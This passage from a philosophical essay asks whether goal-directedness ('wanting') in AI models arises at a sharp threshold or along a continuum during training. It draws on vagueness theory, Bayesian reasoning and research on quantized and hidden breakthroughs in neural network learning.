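If wanting an outcome means reliably bringing it about from many starting points, there is a reason to draw the line at 0.5 rather than at 0.4 or 0.6. A time limit blurs the line, since a model at 0.52 needs 1,250 steps on average to cover those 50. The reason is also only as good as the theory behind it, and a follower of Dretske would see nothing important at 0.5.

A theorist can place systems on a continuum and still distinguish between them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes a continuum of goal-directedness that runs from simple physical systems through organisms to present-day AI. It also proposes tests in which researchers intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have goals or has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Stability comes in degrees, though, so researchers may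 still have to choose a threshold for passing these tests.

A purpose can also justify a line. Suppose that inspecting a model costs a developer 1 unit, and that failing to inspect a model with an unwanted goal costs 20. The developer should inspect whenever the chance of such a goal is above 5%, which might mean starting at checkpoint 3. A court deciding whether a system meant to do something would probably demand much stronger evidence. There are good reasons for both lines, but they settle only what to do, not where wanting begins. Their exact position is also often a little arbitrary. Legislators had good reasons not to set adulthood at 4 or 40, but no good reason to choose 18 over 17 years and 11 months.

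A sharp line is not necessary for every purpose. Spurrett admits that there are few hard boundaries among living things, and that growing and reproducing are not always distinct in plants that send out runners. He sets such cases aside because his argument concerns clear examples of animal action, such as foraging and fighting.

Epistemicists would answer that the cutoff exists whether or not anyone draws it. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, argues that nobody could find the cutoff because knowledge needs a margin for error. If the cutoff for "wants" fell just before checkpoint 6, someone who said that checkpoint 6 wants the object would be right only by luck, since a tiny difference in how people use the word would have put the cutoff after it. If Williamson is right, the objection fails, because our inability to find the cutoff doesn't show that there is none. Many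 philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary talk could set such an exact cutoff.

The objection is strongest against someone who gives a date for when wanting began but no rule for choosing it. Someone who gives a rule and a reason for it can still be wrong, but the disagreement is then about their theory rather than the curve.

### What a smooth change counts against

Smooth change is evidence against theories on which wanting needs a mechanism that works only when complete. Someone might hold, for example, that a model wants something only if a single internal store of its goal feeds every decision, and that half of such a store does nothing. If so, the scores that depend on the store should stay near their starting levels until it is complete and then rise together. If researchers measured the scores often and found that they rose smoothly, that would count against the theory.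 Anyone who thinks that wanting requires an all-or-nothing feeling would face the dilemma that Godfrey-Smith describes for experience.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much trouble. With the earlier illustrative figures, a jump has a probability of 0.8 on the threshold view and 0.6 on the continuum view, so a smooth change has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. For someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely, the probability of the threshold view becomes

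(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

A jump would have moved the same person only to 57%, so a smooth change is the more informative result with these figures. If a more precise test reduced the 0.2 to 0.02, a smooth change would lower the probability of the threshold view to about 5%.

This evidence is weaker if the researchers measure only behaviour. The store might form suddenly and then gradually gain influence over the model's choices. Something similar may happen with planning, since the mid-sized Qwen-3 models already had features for planning "an" that were often too weak to determine their answers. To rule out a sudden start, researchers would need to measure the store itself.

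Butlin's theory and interpretationism lose nothing from a smooth record, since neither requires a jump.

### Smooth averages of sudden changes

A smooth curve can also be the average of many jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that this is how a language model's loss can fall so smoothly with scale while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that at any time it either has a given piece or lacks it. It learns the most useful pieces first. Suppose that the share of examples that need the *k*th piece is proportional to 1/*k*¹⁺ᵅ, for some positive number α, and that every piece lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After a model has learned the first *n* pieces, its remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional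 to

1/*n*ᵅ

This is the smooth curve of a scaling law, although each piece arrived all at once.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to learn 500 versions of sparse parity, the odd-or-even puzzle that Barak and colleagues had studied. They set α to 0.4, so the most common puzzle made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about 1 in 1,800. Even if a network learned the hundredth puzzle instantly, the average loss would fall by only about 0.05% of its starting value, too little to notice on a graph. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

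Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that across 64 such puzzles, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall for a typical single puzzle. They also built two-part puzzles that all shared one part. On one of these, the loss dropped when the network learned the puzzle's own part, levelled off partway, and dropped again when the network learned the shared part. If pursuing a goal also requires several separate skills, it might develop in a few distinct steps, which neither "sudden" nor "smooth" would describe well.

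Language models also show signs of sudden changes beneath a smooth loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a modified version of BERT whose overall loss on held-out text fell smoothly while its ability to model phrases improved in a series of breakthroughs, starting with the longest phrases. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for breakthroughs without deciding in advance which skills to test. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, split each change in the loss into parts due to movement in different directions among the parameters, and grouped the output digits whose curves looked alike. One group consisted almost entirely of digits that required carrying a one, a skill that did not show up when they grouped the ordinary loss curves.

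Kangaslahti and colleagues found that 35.5% of their groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none when they used the ordinary loss. They located a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The count therefore shows that the network was still learning particular skills late in training, but not how abruptly it learned them. They also suggest that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, with little middle ground, but their experiments on small models cannot establish this.

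It is an open question whether large language models learn in small jumps. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but more often it fell at several. They explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on several pieces, each learned in a jump. However, they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they did not have several training runs of each size. Enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so the hypothesis needs independent evidence of what the pieces are.

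The maze model's consistency score could hide jumps, as an average over rewordings of a request can. The score of 74% at checkpoint 7 could mean that the model heads for each of the 50 objects 74% of the time. It could also mean that the model always heads for 24 of them and chooses by the width of the corridor for the other 26, which leads it to the object half the time. In that case, the score of 51% at checkpoint 2 would mean that the model already pursued one object every time, and by checkpoint 10 it would pursue 41. If consistent pursuit is enough for wanting, the early copy would want one object as much as the final copy does, rather than wanting all 50 a little, and each of the final copy's other 40 wants would have its own starting point.
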